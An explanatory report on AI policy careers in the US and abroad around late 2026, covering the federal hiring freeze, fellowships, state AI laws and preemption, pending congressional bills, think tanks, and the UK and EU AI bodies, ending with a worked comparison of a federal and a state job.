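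80,000 Hours warned in its 2026 review that people in government can give the impression that someone is managing the risks of AI when nobody is. The pause on CAISI's public reports makes this concern more concrete, because the public may assume that government-tested models are safe while staff who know otherwise cannot publish their findings.

How much these objections matter depends on the job. A CAISI engineer who tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon does work that the administration wants and its critics value. An adviser who has to defend a policy they think is dangerous is in a much weaker position, and scarcity does little to improve it. The reader who wrote to 80,000 Hours did not give enough detail to tell which kind of job they had, and the right answer probably depended more on that than on anything in the reply.

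### What EA Forum writers suggested

Forum users said little about whether to wait, resign or look for other work. One post relayed the February 2025 report that AISI was about to lose much of its staff. A commenter was not surprised that the administration would remove safety staff, but thought that cutting semiconductor staff too pointed to incompetence, since Trump presumably still wanted the US to be more powerful than China. Neither the post nor the comment advised AISI staff on what to do. NIST later dismissed far fewer people than the report had forecast, so anyone who resigned because of the report may have given up a job they would have kept.

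A later post, from a few months into the layoffs, was more practical but addressed employers. It counted nearly 60,000 dismissals and 80,000 accepted buyouts, and urged effective altruist organisations to recruit from among those leaving. Many of these people wanted to keep working for the public good and were reluctant to join for-profit companies. Several who spoke to the author had never heard of effective altruism or the 80,000 Hours job board. The post suggested partnering with groups that support displaced workers, adapting hiring processes, and paying particular attention to people with cybersecurity and AI safety skills.

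This was sensible advice for organisations with vacancies, but it could help only a small share of those dismissed. The agencies named in the post included the aid agency USAID and the broadcaster Voice of America, whose staff mostly had no background in AI. The adviser's warning about competition still applied to those who did. Searching more widely would help employers find better candidates but would not create more jobs.

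### How fellowships got round the freeze

For newcomers, the most useful alternative to an ordinary federal job was a fellowship with outside funding. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks for up to two years. Horizon pays the fellow's salary and benefits, and the host supervises the work, so an agency could take a fellow during the freeze without filling a vacancy. Horizon's call for applications to the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, which closed in August 2025 during the freeze, still offered agency placements.

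The Horizon fellowship grew during the cuts. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in an early 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate*, that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, including some in the White House and several agencies. It was preparing another 35 for 2026, its largest cohort so far. These totals combine agencies with Congress and think tanks, so they do not show whether agencies were taking as many fellows as before. Binghamton University's 2026 notice to students, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, still listed agency placements for the next cohort.

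The Horizon Institute for Public Service accepts fellows at any career stage and does not require policy experience. Salaries range from $78,000 to more than $190,000, and the upper end is close to Tech Force pay. Before they start, fellows take ten weeks of part-time remote training and get help finding a host. The process avoids federal hiring rules but is not especially quick. Applications for the 2027 cohort closed on 30 August 2026, and fellows have until August 2027 to begin full-time work.

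A fellow who wants to stay at an agency after the funding ends usually has to get a federal appointment there, and the hiring committee's approval then matters. By that time the fellow will know the office and have colleagues who can argue for the post, which is an advantage over outside applicants. But someone who wants a long career in an agency should treat the fellowship as a way to delay facing the restrictions, and hope they have loosened by the time it ends.

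Horizon's Career Accelerator, which began in April 2025, could also help people who had lost federal jobs. The part-time, remote program offers mentoring, training and help with applications to people at any career stage who want to work in AI policy. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, another job advert from early 2026, participants can receive grants of up to $100,000. The second cohort had 45 people, and Horizon had approved 15 grants.

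The freeze on executive branch hiring did not apply to TechCongress, which places technologists with members and committees of Congress. It announced 15 new placements in *Where They're Serving* in April 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* that the US Digital Corps, a two-year federal program for early-career technologists, graduated its largest class in July 2026. Those fellows had probably started before the freeze, so their graduation shows that the program kept its existing fellows but not whether it was still accepting new ones.

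In 2023, the routes 80,000 Hours recommended included the Presidential Management Fellows program, which brought people with advanced degrees into agencies. Trump ordered OPM to end the program in February 2025, but 80,000 Hours still lists it in its 2026 career review as a way into White House offices. 80,000 Hours also cautions in the review that specific recommendations about agencies and roles "age quickly".

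## Are states, Congress, think tanks or other countries better places to work?

In its November 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours recommended state governments, Congress, think tanks and advocacy organisations as employers outside the federal executive branch. The hiring freeze did not apply to any of them. The guide covers only the United States, so it leaves out the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office, which also test or regulate American companies' models.

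### State governments

States often pass laws faster than Congress. One party dominates many state legislatures, so fewer people can block a bill. Legislative staffs are small and often lack technical knowledge, so one capable hire can have an outsized influence, according to the guide. Big companies also tend to follow a large state's rules nationwide, as they did with California's vehicle emissions standards.

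California and New York have already legislated this quickly on advanced AI. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks and report major safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers. New York followed that winter with the RAISE Act, which also focuses on transparency. Congress had not passed a comparable law by then.

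In an EA Forum report surveying AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens had taken the fate of an earlier California bill as a sign that a success of this kind was close. That bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature and failed only because of a veto. SB 53 became law the next year. But Dickens also acknowledged that rules in one place may slow careful developers without slowing reckless ones, and saw this as a reason to prefer global cooperation to national or local regulation.

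Neither state law lets officials block a dangerous model. The laws' larger effect may be on federal policy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks, and cites state bills as an example. The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal from November 2026, would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its sponsors may have borrowed from the states, although leading AI companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

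State jobs are generally less competitive than federal ones and give staff responsibility sooner. 80,000 Hours suggests working in California, New York, Texas, Florida or Washington State, for the legislature, the governor's office or an agency that carries out AI policy. Legislative jobs are insecure because some last only for a session and others end when a member retires or loses a seat. Texas does most of its lawmaking in five months every two years, while California and New York have year-round legislatures with permanent staff. Contacts made in one state may also be of little use elsewhere.

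### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can undo much of this work through preemption. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating some subjects altogether.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws. Senators proposed a narrower version that made about $500 million in broadband funding conditional on states agreeing not to pass new AI rules. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order to weaken state AI laws through lawsuits, conditions on federal funding and a federal framework that would preempt them.

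The order could not repeal a state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. State law still mattered to AI companies in November, when WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised them to check that any voluntary commitments were consistent with it. The order may have discouraged some legislators from proposing new laws, but any bills it prevented can't be counted.

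Proposals in Congress have since become friendlier to the states. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. By December none of the three main bills would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

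Preemption could still return. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law must replace the patchwork of state rules to do any good. A bill also needs the president's signature unless Congress can override a veto. His administration has asked for preemption, so sponsors might offer it in exchange for his signature. The people most exposed are those hired to write state bills like SB 53. The June draft's preemption clause focused on laws about developing models, so it would have had little effect on, for example, a state employee working on schools' use of AI.

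### Congress

Congress writes national laws, sets the federal budget and oversees the agencies. Many staff jobs require only a bachelor's degree. A strong performer can rise from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, much faster than someone starting in a junior agency job.

Work in Congress is hard and pays badly at first, unless a fellowship such as TechCongress covers the salary. Interns spend much of their time answering phones. Staff often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, and most cover many subjects besides AI. They almost always work for one party, and few switch later. Their jobs also depend on their boss winning elections, so Congress is a poor choice for someone who wants job security.

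As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours expects staff to have more influence in the Senate than in the House, in committees than in members' personal offices, and in the majority than in the minority. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, following the November 2026 midterms. New committee chairs will be hiring, so this is a good time for Democrats who know about AI to apply. Republicans will probably find fewer committee jobs, but their expertise may be scarcer. Only one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is sponsoring the SAFE AI Act.

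Someone could work in Congress for years without seeing a major AI bill become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, offers a more hopeful example. The FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to an introduced bill in only seven weeks, with support from both parties. But by December, Republican Jay Obernolte, who had co-led the original, was not formally backing the revised version.

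Staff can also have influence through the many measures that pass as part of bills Congress has to approve each year. The 2026 defence authorisation act, for example, included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Staff also prepare hearings and investigations, which don't require a new law. In early December 2026, members of both chambers questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China. WilmerHale expects more oversight in 2027.

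### What the December 2026 bills would mean for jobs

All three main bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, according to a press release republished by Targeted News Service. The bills differ in who would test the models, and so in where new jobs would appear.

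| Bill | Who would test models | Control over release | Likely location of most new testing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | Independent testers, with licensing staff at Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent testers |

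A new regulator would need many more specialists than CAISI can afford on its current budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that an earlier proposal for mandatory assessments would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Passing one of these bills could therefore lead the government to recruit the kind of people it fired in 2025. But these recruits would face the same hiring committees and weak early job protections as others unless Congress made an exception.

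These jobs may also be years away. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in mid-2027, the main rules would begin around January 2029, when the next president takes office. It would be unwise to turn down another job now in the hope of working for this regulator.

Some demand for staff will come before any of the bills passes. Representative Don Beyer, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, says the sponsors are still seeking expert advice on the text, which creates work for congressional staff and think tanks. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so auditing firms may need people too. Someone who learns to audit models now would be well prepared for a job at the regulator later.

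### Think tanks and advocacy groups

Think tanks research policy and try to persuade officials to adopt it. They have no formal power, and their influence is hard to predict. Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Wilson Center think tank, said that if people judge think tanks by whether governments adopt their policies, "most would probably fail most of the time".

For a beginner, the main benefit of working at a think tank is training. Junior researchers learn to write for officials, publish under their own names and meet people in Washington. Many later become congressional staff, and some follow a senior colleague into a new administration. Someone who joined in early 2027 would have about two years to build a reputation before the next presidential transition. Many think tanks also hire people who are not US citizens, while most federal jobs require citizenship.

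These jobs depend on funding that can change with the political climate. Applicants may also face competition from former federal staff, as the 80,000 Hours adviser warned. That competition is probably strongest for senior policy jobs, where experience inside an agency is a clear advantage.

Advocacy groups lobby more than research organisations do. Dickens thinks they also need people more, because research on AI policy reduces risk only if governments or companies act on it. Dickens cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and recommends talking to policymakers and drafting legislation. This work seems especially useful now that Congress has several serious bills to revise.

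Dickens also reports that some people whose judgment they respect believe advocacy backfires by default, and admits to having no background in policy. The LinkedIn count is crude, since many people do both kinds of work. Even if the count is right, a shortage of advocates may mean that donors have funded few advocacy jobs, not that jobs are going unfilled, so a job seeker should check for funding before choosing this route.

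### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute is the more natural choice for someone who wants to test models. It is far better funded than CAISI and is part of a government department, so its findings can reach ministers directly. But it has relied on companies to give it access voluntarily and has had no legal power to demand it.

That access may also depend on the US government. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the Trump administration as now running a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework for this system by mid-October, and Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose early access to some of the models it most wants to test.

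The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use the EU's AI Act to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and restrict their sale. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules apply to American companies that offer models in the EU.

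Few Americans can work for the EU AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute. EU staff rules normally require citizenship of a member state, and the AI Office hires many specialists on fixed-term contracts. Most UK civil service posts are open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and some other Europeans who already have residence rights. The AI Security Institute has sometimes invited people outside these groups to apply, so an American with strong technical skills may find it useful to check each advert. An American with Irish citizenship could apply to both.

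The usual argument for staying in the United States is that the federal government has authority over the leading AI companies. For this reason, 80,000 Hours expects it to be the world's most consequential AI regulator. Dickens focused on US policy for a similar reason. Dickens thought Britain seemed to lead in AI policy but was unsure how much British rules affect the risk of human extinction.

The EU's powers weaken this argument but do not defeat it. A US company can keep a model out of Europe and continue developing it at home, where US authorities could still intervene. The SAFE AI Act, for instance, would require tests before a company used a new model internally. US jurisdiction is a good reason for an American who could work in either place to stay. The AI Office still offers real power over the same companies to Europeans who cannot get a US federal job.

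### A worked comparison: federal agency or state legislature?

Suppose a US citizen has time to prepare properly for only one application, either for a policy post at a federal agency or for a permanent post with a committee of California's legislature. A simple way to compare the two is to multiply each post's influence by the chance of being hired and the chance that the post lasts two years. The numbers here are illustrative.

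| | Federal agency post | State legislative post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being hired | 10% | 30% |
| Chance the post lasts two years | 70% | 80% |
| Influence, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Result | 0.10 × 0.70 × 10 = 0.70 | 0.30 × 0.80 × 4 = 0.96 |

The state post ranks higher in the table because it is easier to get. This ranking depends on the assumption that the federal post is 2.5 times as influential as the state one. If the true figure is more than about 3.4, the federal post ranks higher. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it depends heavily on the particular job. It might easily exceed 3.4 for a job testing unreleased models at CAISI, but not for one advising officials who ignore the advice.

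Preemption could also reverse the answer. The federal post would again be better if there were more than about a 27% chance that Congress would make the state post worthless. Preemption probably wouldn't make it completely worthless, though, since its holder could move to other AI laws and would keep the skills they had learned.

The result also changes if the applicant already has both offers. The chance of being hired no longer matters, so the federal post scores 7 (0.70 × 10) and the state post 3.2 (0.80 × 4). On these numbers, the federal post is the better choice for someone with both offers, even though the state post is the better choice for someone who can prepare only one application.
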